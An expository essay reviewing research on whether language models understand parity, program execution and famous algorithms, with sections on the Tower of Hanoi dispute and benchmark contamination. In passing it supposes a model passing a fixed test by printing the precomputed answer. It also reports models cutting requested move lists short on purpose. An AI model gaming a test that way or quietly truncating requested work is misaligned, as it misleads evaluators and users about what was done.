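When a transformer's weights are set to compute parity on long strings, almost any small change to them makes it compute something else. Training is therefore unlikely to find such settings or stay at them. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the solutions for parity became more sensitive to such changes as the training strings got longer, while the sensitivity of those for majority hardly changed. This would also explain why a transformer that has learned parity on short strings usually fails on longer ones. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward, learn parity easily and keep working on longer strings.

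The theory does not fully explain GPT-5.2's error, because it concerns long strings and networks that researchers trained on parity itself. At five bits, a network could store all 32 answers. The training data probably matters too. The web has many parity programs but probably few lists of bit strings with their parities. If so, a model gets plenty of practice writing the program but very little executing it in a single pass.

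Parity is easy under another theory. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of transformers that limits how much information can pass from one part of the input to the next. If a string is cut in two at any point, one bit about the first part is enough to work out the parity of the whole string. Working out the majority requires knowing whether 1s or 0s are ahead in the first part and by how much, which takes more bits as the string grows. By this measure majority is harder than parity, but sensitivity suggests the reverse. This theory is about what a network with limited communication can compute, while the sensitivity theory is about what training is likely to find.

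### What written steps change

If a model writes down the running value after each bit, no single pass has to deal with the whole string, because each new value depends only on the previous value and one new bit. The function that computes it has a sensitivity of 2 however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin found that the sharpness disappears when a transformer can write out intermediate results.

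Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a related but harder problem, in which the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of the bits. They proved that if training uses only the final answers, and the error signal may contain a little noise, no method that relies on that signal is guaranteed to solve the problem in a reasonable number of steps. With 16 bits of which 8 count, for example, there are 12,870 possible subsets. A guess that is wrong about even one bit agrees with the right answer only half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show how close it is to the right subset.

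The researchers then broke the task into pairs. For 8 hidden bits, the model computes the parity of each of four pairs, combines the four results into two, and then combines those into one. When the training data included the correct intermediate values, a simplified one-layer transformer learned the task in a single update. The main difficulty in this problem is finding out which bits count, whereas in ordinary parity they all do. In both problems, though, intermediate steps help because each step can have its own error signal.

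Writing out steps does help language models, though not always as much as the theory might suggest. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 49.6 percent on parity without chain of thought, no better than guessing. With chain of thought, it scored 76.5 percent and wrote more than 10,000 characters on average. A model of similar size with special training for such tasks scored 98.3 percent and wrote about 1,700 characters. Qwen3-8B had ample room to write and still got almost a quarter of the strings wrong, so accuracy also depends on how a model uses its steps.

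A model can misread the string. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on copying strings of roughly 128 to 4,000 bits. All became less accurate as the strings got longer, and they did especially badly on strings with many repeated stretches. A model that loses its place while copying a string will also lose it while computing parity, even if it has learned the rule. This is a plausible cause of errors on 500-bit strings, but not on five-bit strings.

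A model can also make errors when it has too few tokens to reason with. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used on majority and two other tasks grew roughly in proportion to the length of the input, and that its performance dropped sharply when they limited that number.

### From writing code to executing it

Researchers noticed the gap between writing and executing code in some of the first large models that could program. In 2021 Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google tested models with up to 137 billion parameters. The largest solved about 60 percent of a set of short Python problems in at least one of many attempts. But the models were generally unable to predict what a given program would output. Their predictions were best when the prompt contained a description of the program and some worked examples instead of the code itself. Austin and colleagues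 concluded that the models were in some sense not really reading the code.

In 2024 Alex Gu and colleagues built a benchmark, CRUXEval, to test this kind of prediction. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, and the model must predict either the output for a given input or an input that produces a given output. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the functions are simple enough for an undergraduate programmer to work out mentally. GPT-4 predicted 81 percent of the outputs correctly when it used chain of thought.

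Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that this gap between describing a procedure and carrying it out is general to language models. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave 9.11 as larger than 9.9 and their difference as 0.21. When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly and used the same two numbers as an example, this time with the right result. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that it comes from the way transformers work. In this account, learning to predict text teaches a model to describe a procedure and, separately, to produce typical answers, but nothing makes the model follow the procedure when it answers.

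That part of the argument fits parity well. Zhang also claims that the feedforward parts of a transformer, which process each position separately after attention, can only approximate exact operations. This claim is too strong for parity, because Chiang and Cholak's transformer uses these parts to find the exact position that matches the count. The difficulty is training a transformer to do this. Zhang accepts that written steps and outside tools help, but considers them workarounds that don't fix the underlying problem.

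Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) found in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* that two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both predicted 99 percent of CRUXEval outputs correctly. They then tested both models on ten new inputs for each of 684 of the programs. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99 percent, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80 percent and was right on every input for only 56 percent of the programs.

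GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76 percent when Spiess and colleagues changed only the variable names. New names don't make a program harder to execute, so the original score may partly reflect familiarity with a published benchmark. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano, however, stayed at 97 percent on the new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suspect that the way OpenAI compressed it made it more robust. The difference may also come from how long each model reasoned, since the researchers left them all on their default settings.

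*CRUXEval*'s functions are also very short. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses 371 longer programs, most of them solutions to programming contests, and allows no tools. Each program comes with one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a longer one. One program, for instance, processes a string of bits. Its short input is 00110, and its long input is 01 repeated 501 times. The best of the seven model settings was GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with high reasoning:

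| What the model had to predict | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final output, shorter run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Final output, longer run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Values of variables during a loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Values of variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

Reasoning made a larger difference than the length of the run. Across all the models, switching the same Python programs to the longer input turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones. A longer input can also involve larger numbers and run different branches of the program, so length may not be the only cause.

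Even a simple yes-or-no question about a program gets harder for a model as the program grows. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, asked open models whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error and, if it stopped, which rule it broke. The models were much less accurate on longer and more complex programs.

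Training can make a model much better at predicting what code does without making it better at fixing bugs. Meta trained a model with 8 billion parameters on records of what happens inside Python programs as they run. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports that this raised the model's score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6 to 73.9 percent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, went from 18.6 to 18.4 percent.

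### A person with one second

One reply to Austin and colleagues' result is that people would also fail if they had to answer as quickly. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a single pass performs a limited number of sequential operations. If the human brain manages about a hundred sequential operations per second, a pass corresponds to less than a second of thought. Few programmers could look at an unfamiliar function for one second and name the first token of its output.

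This is a good reply to anyone who takes the failures as proof that neural networks can never understand code. It doesn't show that the model understood the code, though, because a person who has looked at a function for only a second doesn't understand it either. The comparison is also rough, because a layer performs many calculations in parallel and nobody knows how many of them correspond to one step in a brain. People also have to recognise the characters on the page, while the model receives them as tokens.

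The reply is less convincing for 11000, because most people can see at a glance that it has two 1s.

### Running the program

Another reply is that a model that can write the program doesn't need to execute it itself, because it can have a computer run the code, much as an engineer uses a calculator. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) shows how much this can help. Liu gave Gemini models drawings of points and lines and asked, for example, how many spanning trees they contained (ways to keep just enough lines to connect all the points without forming a loop). In 115 of the main model's 144 errors, it had copied down the drawing correctly but then miscounted.

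With chain of thought, that model got only 2 of 292 answers exactly right when the correct number was a million or more. Liu then gave it exact lists of the lines in larger drawings, had it write programs and ran those programs. The model got 57 of 60 answers right this way, although some of the answers had more than 30 digits.

Writing and running a program is a legitimate way to solve the task for anyone who only wants the right answer. The model needs skill to choose a suitable method, turn it into working code and enter the data correctly. The same point came up in a dispute about whether models can solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But the computer runs the program, so a correct result isn't evidence that the model can carry out the steps itself. The result also doesn't show whether the model worked out the method or remembered it. Mathematicians have known a formula for counting spanning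 trees since the nineteenth century, and parity programs are even easier to find.

### What a failed execution says about the rule

A model that answers in a single pass has no written program to follow. The weights that let it write `p = 1 - p` don't necessarily make the network switch between two states as it processes 11000. A wrong answer therefore shows that the model lacks a reliable single-pass procedure for that string, but the model might still answer correctly if it could write the rule down and apply it one bit at a time.

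Misjudging a short string is weak evidence against understanding if understanding means being able to use the rule with enough time and space. It is stronger evidence on a mechanistic view, which requires a general procedure inside the network. Even then, one error can't show whether the network carried out a general procedure incorrectly or relied on a table of memorized answers that didn't include the string. On either view, a correct program doesn't show that the model will judge short strings correctly without running the program.

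A failure would be more informative if the model wrote out its steps, because a tester could find the step that went wrong. Suppose a model works through 11000 and writes "odd, even, odd, even, odd". It has switched at every bit, including the 0s. If it does the same on other strings, it is applying the wrong rule, and its correct program starts to look merely memorized. If it instead writes "odd, even, even, even" and stops, it has skipped a bit but treated the others correctly. Its final answer is still right, because the skipped bit was a 0.

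## What does a correct program show when the problem is famous?

A model that misjudges 11000 may still have grasped the parity rule, but a correct program is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Although the program contains the full rule, many people have published the same few lines, and a model that has memorized them can reproduce them without working anything out.

### From the program to the rule

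Anyone who takes the program as proof of understanding is relying on an argument like this:

1. The model wrote a program for parity, and the program is correct.
2. A correct program gives the right answer for every string, including strings that nobody has ever written down.
3. To write such a program, the model must have worked out the general rule.
4. Whatever has worked out the general rule understands parity.

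Correctness is easy to check for parity, because a programmer can verify five lines by reading them. Longer programs need tests, which can miss errors. A correct parity function also works on strings of any length, but that doesn't by itself show that the model that produced it understands parity, since a photocopy of the function would work on 500-bit strings as well as the original does.

The word "must" makes the third step too strong. Somebody once worked out the rule, but if the problem is famous, it need not have been the model. The model could have recited a stored program, or retrieved the idea and put it in new words. A weaker version of the step would be that the program is best explained by the model having worked out the rule. That inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how easily recall could have produced the same code.

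The last step depends on what counts as understanding. Even under a generous definition, a model that has the rule can fail to apply it in a single pass.

### What one success is worth

Suppose that there are only two kinds of model: one that understands the problem and one that can only recall programs. By Bayes' rule, a correct program changes the odds between them like this:

odds after = odds before × P(correct program | understands) / P(correct program | only recalls)

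In a hypothetical example, a model that understands the task writes correct code 99 percent of the time. If the problem is famous, a model that only recalls solutions might do so 95 percent of the time. The ratio of these success rates is 1.04, so a correct program raises the probability that the model understands the task from 50 to 51 percent. On a new problem, the model that relies on recall has no stored solution and might succeed 5 percent of the time. The ratio is then 19.8, and a correct program raises the probability from 50 to 95 percent.

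| How often recall alone succeeds | Chance that the model understands, after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (famous problem) | 51% | 17% |
| 50% | 66% | 2% |
| 5% (new problem) | 95% | 1% |

For a famous problem like parity, a model's failure to write a correct program is more informative than its success. If a model couldn't write a parity program at all, we would have good reason to doubt that it understands parity.

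Asking for the program again doesn't help, because a model that has stored it can produce it every time. Testing other famous problems adds little. Even if the results were independent, it would take more than 70 correct programs for famous problems to provide as much evidence as one for a new problem. Someone who initially gave understanding a 10 percent chance would raise that to 10.4 percent after a correct program for the famous problem, or to 69 percent after one for the new problem.

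The success rate of recall matters much more here than the success rate of understanding. If the new problem is so hard that a model that understands solves it only 60 percent of the time, a success still raises the probability that the model understands from 50 to 92 percent. But suppose instead that there is a one-in-five chance that the "new" problem is in the training data, and that recall then works 95 percent of the time. Recall alone would succeed 23 percent of the time, and a success would raise the probability of understanding from 50 to only 81 percent.

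A programmer who could derive the parity function will usually type it from memory, and a model may do the same. Signs of recall therefore make a model's program poor evidence of understanding, but they don't show that the model lacks understanding.

### How often recall works

The 95 percent in the example is a guess. Maveli and colleagues tried to measure how well models reproduce famous algorithms with their benchmark, AlgoREval. Its 599 problems cover 77 algorithms and seven programming languages. They tested 15 models, 13 of which have openly available weights and between 7 and 34 billion parameters. These 13 passed 41.2 percent of the problems on average. (Maveli and colleagues give this as the figure for all 15, but including the two closed models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, raises it to 45.5 percent.)

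The scores ranged from 12.9 percent for CodeLlama-34B, the largest of the open models, to 88.0 percent for gpt-oss-20B. So smaller models can't be relied on to reproduce even algorithms that are widely available on the web. If recall succeeded 41 percent of the time, a correct program would raise the probability that the model understands the task from 50 percent to 71 percent, instead of to 51 percent.

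That average would be the wrong figure for parity, though, because it includes graph algorithms that need much longer programs. None of the models was at the frontier when the benchmark appeared, and a stronger model probably recalls more.

The form of a problem affected how often models solved it. Many of the problems concern graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. A program can receive a graph as a list of joined pairs or as a grid of numbers with one row and one column for each point. When Maveli and colleagues switched from the list to the grid, pass rates for the same model and algorithm dropped by over ten percentage points. Someone who understood the algorithm could convert one format into the other with a few extra lines of code, so the drop suggests that the models relied on the form in which the algorithm usually appears. It could also mean that the grid versions are easier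 to get wrong.

They also put an outline of the algorithm in the prompt. This raised the pass rate from 12.9 to 15.8 percent on the 219 problems that the models found hardest, but made almost no difference across all problems. The outline should have helped a lot if the models had failed only because they had forgotten the algorithm. Much of the difficulty must therefore have been in turning the outline into working code, at least for these models.

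To find out whether the models were reciting, Maveli and colleagues compared different models' programs for the same problem. None of the 2,625 pairs were identical, and the average text similarity was only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate comparison, 80 percent of pairs used the same underlying approach. This fits retrieval, but two models could also produce different programs by reciting different tutorials. Comparing the programs with the training data would test for recitation directly.

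The scoring can be too lenient or too strict. Each problem has only one fixed test input, which appears in the prompt, so a program can pass although it would fail on other inputs. A model could even work out the answer for that input and write a program that prints it. But the output has to match exactly. GPT-4o-mini's program correctly found the bridges in a graph (the lines whose removal would split it) but failed because it didn't sort them. Maveli and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't confirm that every algorithm was in every model's training data.

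### Solving problems with the instructions missing

If a model solves a problem that the prompt doesn't fully state, it must have got the missing details from somewhere else. *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar and D'Ambros, 2022) used this idea to look for memorisation in Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model based on GPT-3. The study used 115 Python exercises from HackerRank, a website where programmers practise and compete. Codex solved 111 of them without examples in the prompt, and the other four when given a few.

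They then removed or changed parts of the problem statements:

| What the prompt contained | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| The problem without its input and output formats | 100 | 84 |
| Only the first sentence, which doesn't state the goal | 88 | 33 |
| The problem with a different goal | 20 | 3 |

The missing formats are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model could often guess them without having seen the particular exercise. Programming exercises tend to follow the same conventions, such as giving the number of items on the first line.

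Guessing is a much less likely explanation for how Codex supplied the missing goals. One prompt said only that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet with students' IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote a program that computed the average mark, read the input in the format of the original exercise and passed all the exercise's tests. A programmer might guess that someone wants an average, but would have trouble guessing the rest.

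Solving a problem from its first sentence shows that the model had stored it, but the model may also understand it. The errors on problems with changed goals are stronger evidence against understanding. Codex solved an exercise that asked for the sum of the elements of a set, but when Karmakar and D'Ambros asked for the product instead, it still wrote the program for the sum. Multiplying the elements is no harder than adding them, so a lack of programming skill doesn't explain the error. Codex seems to have reproduced the stored solution instead of following the request. However, the sample of 20 problems was small, and the researchers chose problems that were easy to alter.

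They also tried variations on some other problems, including one close to parity. A standard test problem asks for the exclusive or (XOR) of two strings of bits, which is the parity of the two bits in each position. Codex got it right but failed on XNOR, which gives the opposite result in each position. Swapping the two outputs is enough to turn one program into the other.

Codex did better on Fizz Buzz, a common interview exercise about numbers divisible by 3 or 5. It handled almost all of the other divisors tested, although it sometimes treated "twenty-three" as 2 minus 3. With those other divisors, it must have been adapting a stored solution or deriving a new one, since a recited program would have kept the usual 3 and 5. So even this early model did more than recite memorised programs. It could change the numbers in a familiar program more reliably than it could change what the program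 did.

In the same year, however, researchers at DeepMind found no sign that AlphaCode, their model for programming contests, had copied the core logic of its solutions from its training data. They searched for the longest stretches of text that its solutions shared with that data. These were about as long as the stretches that human contestants' solutions shared with it, and they were mostly routine code for reading the input.

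The two findings are compatible. The HackerRank exercises had been online with solutions for years, whereas DeepMind tested AlphaCode on contest problems newer than its training data. DeepMind also searched for recited code, so it would have found little overlap if a model had rebuilt a known method with its own variable names and layout.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 researchers argued in public about a problem even more famous than parity. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The usual program is about as short as the one for parity:

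```python
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print(source, "->", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)
```

The program moves all the disks except the largest out of the way, moves the largest, and then puts the others back on top. It uses the same method to move the smaller stacks.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked models to list the moves that solve the Tower of Hanoi. They tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but the models' accuracy fell to near zero with more disks, usually from about eight. Near this point, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the algorithm in the prompt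 didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had limits in exact computation and failed to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, replied that the failures came from the format of the test. At about 10 tokens a move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 or 13 disks at most. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before that, but argued that they were cutting their answers short on purpose. One wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

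Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua function that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen thinks the models understood the algorithm and the original test mostly measured their ability to write out a long list of moves.

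The best argument for this view is that even a tiny error rate makes a mistake likely in a long list. If a model gets each token right 99.99 percent of the time, its chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error is below 37 percent. People who know the puzzle well would also make mistakes in a list of a thousand moves.

But writing a Tower of Hanoi function for 15 disks is no harder than writing one for three, because the same function works for any number. A correct function is therefore one success on a famous problem, however many moves it would print. In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models' training data probably contains standard programs for these puzzles, so letting a model answer with code would not show whether it can reason through the steps.

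The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. He compared the models to a student who complains, when asked to integrate by hand, that software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the concept. Marcus accepted that models could "download the right code", but expected this to help less with new problems. A model that understood the program should also be able to follow it for 255 moves, which is well within the token limit.

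Marcus had earlier used the puzzle's fame differently, in an essay that Communications of the ACM reprinted as *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. He called the failures embarrassing because so much code for the puzzle is freely available. That complaint would be fair if the model had failed to write a program, but it is less fair when the model failed to list the moves, because having seen the code doesn't make the list any shorter.

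Both sides sometimes had to concede points. Shojaee and colleagues had also tested a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river by boat. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so models had been marked down for failing to solve impossible problems. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, along with Tower of Hanoi problems of more than 12 disks. However, they noted that the models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. They suggested that larger river-crossing problems are rarer on the web, which would explain why models did so much better on the longer but more familiar Tower of Hanoi.

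They also responded to the suggestion that supplying the algorithm hadn't helped because the models had already memorized it. They repeated the test with a checker-jumping puzzle, which seems to be less familiar and takes fewer moves. Supplying the algorithm again made no meaningful difference. This is the best evidence for their view, since it suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps whether or not they had memorized the method.

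The long correct stretches in the models' lists could come from memory. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about 100 moves right before its first error. But the first 127 moves of the shortest solution only transfer the top seven disks to another peg. A model that had memorized the seven-disk solution could produce them all by relabelling the pegs.

### What later tests found

Several groups have since tested the explanation that the models ran out of space or chose to stop. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had to give a complete Tower of Hanoi solution in a single answer, and none was cut off. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Length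 was therefore not the whole problem, although continuing from the middle of the puzzle adds a difficulty, because the model has to work out from the position how far it has got.

The same study found little fault with the models on the river-crossing puzzle. With a boat for four, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved problems with 100 pairs of people, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. A puzzle with a long solution is evidently not hard if each move is easy to find.

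Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, assume that the sudden drop in accuracy means a model lacks a general method. They expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually and pattern matching to collapse. They tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50 percent beyond a certain size.

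Their own formula gives a reason to doubt this. If a model gets each move right with probability p, its chance of completing the puzzle is about p raised to the number of moves. With p = 0.99, that is 73 percent for five disks, 28 percent for seven, 8 percent for eight and less than 1 percent for nine. Such a model follows the method equally well at every size, but its chance of completing the puzzle collapses because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

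Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple formula doesn't fit the data well, because a model's errors aren't independent of each other. In their account, small errors in attention build up over a long task until they cross a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, and on two numbers that they fit to the data: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, their formula reduces to

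accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)).

For example, if r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200. So a steady level of noise can produce a plateau followed by a steep drop.

They tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results closely but failed completely in one case, which they attribute to additional effects. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses. A good fit shows that the models' errors grew with length as they would if noise accumulated, but it doesn't show that the models were following the right rule.

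If slips are the problem, checking each step should fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate run of a model, which received only what it needed for that step. They repeated each step until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and threw out answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting. If the right move competes with a single wrong one and has probability p, it wins with probability

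1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, a run of 20 disks would have about a 34 percent chance of finishing without an error. A lead of four votes would raise that to about 99 percent. Meyerson and colleagues' system completed all the moves correctly using only relatively small models without special training in reasoning.

This is strong evidence that a model can make the individual moves, but weaker evidence that it understands the puzzle, because the researchers decided how to divide the task and their software kept track of the steps. A person who follows instructions one card at a time might never learn what the puzzle is about. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates planning from execution further. In its task, the model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number, then lists of words whose numbers it must add to a running total. Like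 parity, this requires no plan beyond updating one value, so any mistakes are in execution.

The economist Kevin Bryan, in a comment that appears in thezvi's *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, offered a possible explanation for why models reason less on the largest puzzles. He argued that someone who has five minutes for an hour's work will give an approximate answer, and that training teaches reasoning models to do the same. This might explain why a model stops early, but it explains less well why a model makes an illegal move near the start of a list.

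Together, these tests make the failures on long lists look less like proof that the models lacked the rule, but they don't strengthen the short program as evidence that the models had it. Stronger evidence would require changing the puzzle so that the familiar program no longer solves it, then asking for a new program. Neither Lawsen nor Shojaee and colleagues did this.

### Does valid Python show a grasp of its grammar?

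There has been a similar argument about the grammar of programming languages, which determines whether a program is well formed, regardless of what it does. A function can be grammatical but wrong. For example, if `p = 1 - p` in the parity function becomes `p = 1`, Python still accepts the function, but it now reports whether the string contains any 1s.

A language model can be much better at writing valid syntax than at solving programming problems, as early models were. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2022) cites a 2021 test in which only about 3 percent of one model's solutions to introductory problems failed because of syntax errors. The best model in that test passed every check on just 3.9 percent of those problems. Models have improved enormously since then.

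Veres's argument was originally about human language. Some researchers had taken the success of neural networks as a sign that language doesn't depend on grammatical rules. Veres replied that the networks are also good at producing Python, and Python certainly has such rules, because its designers wrote them down. Veres seems right to conclude that success at producing sentences can't show that a language has no grammar.

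In a later discussion, Veres made the stronger claim that models' ability to reproduce Python shows that they are not informative about its grammar. A reader objected that valid code may not be enough to prove that a model grasps the grammar, but a model that can produce it is surely more likely to grasp the grammar than one that can't. Veres then restricted the claim to models that produce Python without any internal operations that correspond to the rules of the grammar.

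The reader's point follows from the same odds as before. Valid code is some evidence that a model has grasped the grammar, as long as such a model is more likely to write valid code than one that hasn't, even if the ratio is only 1.04. Veres's restricted claim avoids this objection by assuming that the model has no such operations, which the 2022 paper also treats as a hypothesis. But someone looking at a model's code would want to know whether that assumption is true of the model.

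A theoretical result helps Veres's side. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) draws on work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan about a learner that receives only valid strings from an unknown language. Such a learner can eventually produce new valid strings even when it can't identify the language. Suppose it has received 11, 0110 and 11000. The language might be all strings with an even number of 1s, or all strings of bits. The learner can keep producing new strings that are valid in both languages by adding 0s to the end of strings it has received, so it never has to find out which language is the right one.

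This learner avoids invalid strings by keeping to a narrow range of valid ones. It never produces a string such as 10101010, which is also valid in both languages. Zhao notes that other researchers have proved a general trade-off between producing only valid strings and covering the whole range of a language. The variety of a model's code therefore matters as well as its validity. If a thousand valid programs all follow one template, they are weak evidence that the model grasps Python's grammar, because it could produce them by keeping to a similarly narrow range. Valid programs that combine Python's constructions in unusual ways are better evidence.

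## How much does familiarity distort test scores, and how is it detected?

A model can use recall to write a correct program for a famous problem or score highly on a famous benchmark. The measured effect on scores ranges from zero to tens of percentage points. It depends largely on whether the training data contained the exact test items with their answers or only many examples of the same kind of task.

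### Four forms of familiarity

Suppose a benchmark contains this item: "Write a Python function that returns 1 if a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise." The training data could help a model with it in four ways, from strongest to weakest:

| What the training data contained | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact item with its answer | The benchmark's own file of questions and solutions |
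| A paraphrase or translation | A German exercise about whether an odd number of lamps is lit, with a solution in Java |
| Problems of the same type | Tutorials on error checking with parity bits |
| Frequent words or numbers | Many mentions of the string 1000 and few of 11000 |

Exact items and paraphrases count as contamination. The other two forms don't, because no test item has leaked, but they can still raise a score.

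Developers often try to prevent contamination by removing training text that exactly matches test items. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched the training data for 13-word sequences that also appeared in test items. This kind of filter catches the benchmark's own file but misses the German exercise, which shares no such sequence with the test item. It also leaves in the tutorials, which is desirable because a model trained without any text about odd and even numbers would be of little use.

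In 2023 Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on reworded or translated items from several benchmarks. Its scores rose to about the level of GPT-4, a far stronger model, and the usual search for shared word sequences didn't detect the reworded items.

It also matters whether the question and answer appear together in the training data. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated two models, LLaMA-33B and StarCoder, on test items found in their published training data and on altered versions they would not have seen. When the training data had the question and answer side by side, the models' code was 6 to 22 percent closer to the reference solution than on the altered versions. When it had only one of them, or both in separate places, there was no significant difference. These scores measure how closely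 the code resembles the reference, not whether it works.

Later training can also remove the advantage. Yang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and deliberately included test items. The model scored much higher on those items when tested immediately, but the difference was no longer significant after it had trained on many other examples of the task.

### Benchmark solutions in public code

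Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack, for solutions to two sets of short Python problems, MBPP (500 test problems) and HumanEval (164). Their software moved through the code one character at a time and counted the edits needed to turn each stretch into the benchmark's solution. They then ran the 500 closest matches for each problem through a plagiarism detector designed for teachers, which compares the structure of programs and ignores variable names and spacing.

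These are the shares of solutions with a perfect match by either measure:

| Benchmark | In the Pile | In the Stack |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |

The Stack's developers had already used string matching to remove both benchmarks, so its matches are examples of what such a filter leaves behind.

StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 72 percent of the MBPP problems whose solutions were most similar to its training data (the top tenth) and 22 percent of the least similar tenth. Difficulty could explain part of that gap, because simple functions are easier to write and more common on the web. Riddell and colleagues checked this with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile instead. StarCoderBase solved 71 percent of the 104 problems with a perfect match in the Stack, against 34 percent of the rest. CodeGen-NL solved only 11.5 percent of the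 same 104 problems, below its overall score of 19.6 percent, so these problems were not easier in general. The check is less useful for HumanEval, because most of its problems found in the Pile were also in the Stack.

This result is probably consistent with the finding that an answer alone doesn't help, even though Riddell and colleagues searched only for solutions. Code on the web often comes with a comment or function name that describes the task, so many of their matches probably included the question too. One of StarCoderBase's failures fits this explanation. The model failed a problem that required finding the closest number smaller than n, although its training data contained code like `return N - 1` at least ten times. Such a short line appears in many kinds of programs, and little connects it to that task.

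### New questions for an old test

If no one can search the training data, a tester can write a new test as hard as the old one and compare a model's scores on the two. GSM8k, released by OpenAI in 2021, is a set of school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

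The new problems were carefully matched to the old ones in difficulty. When people tried to pick out one new problem among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. If a model does worse on the new problems, greater difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

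Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Almost every version and size of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on them. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could do more than repeat stored answers. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

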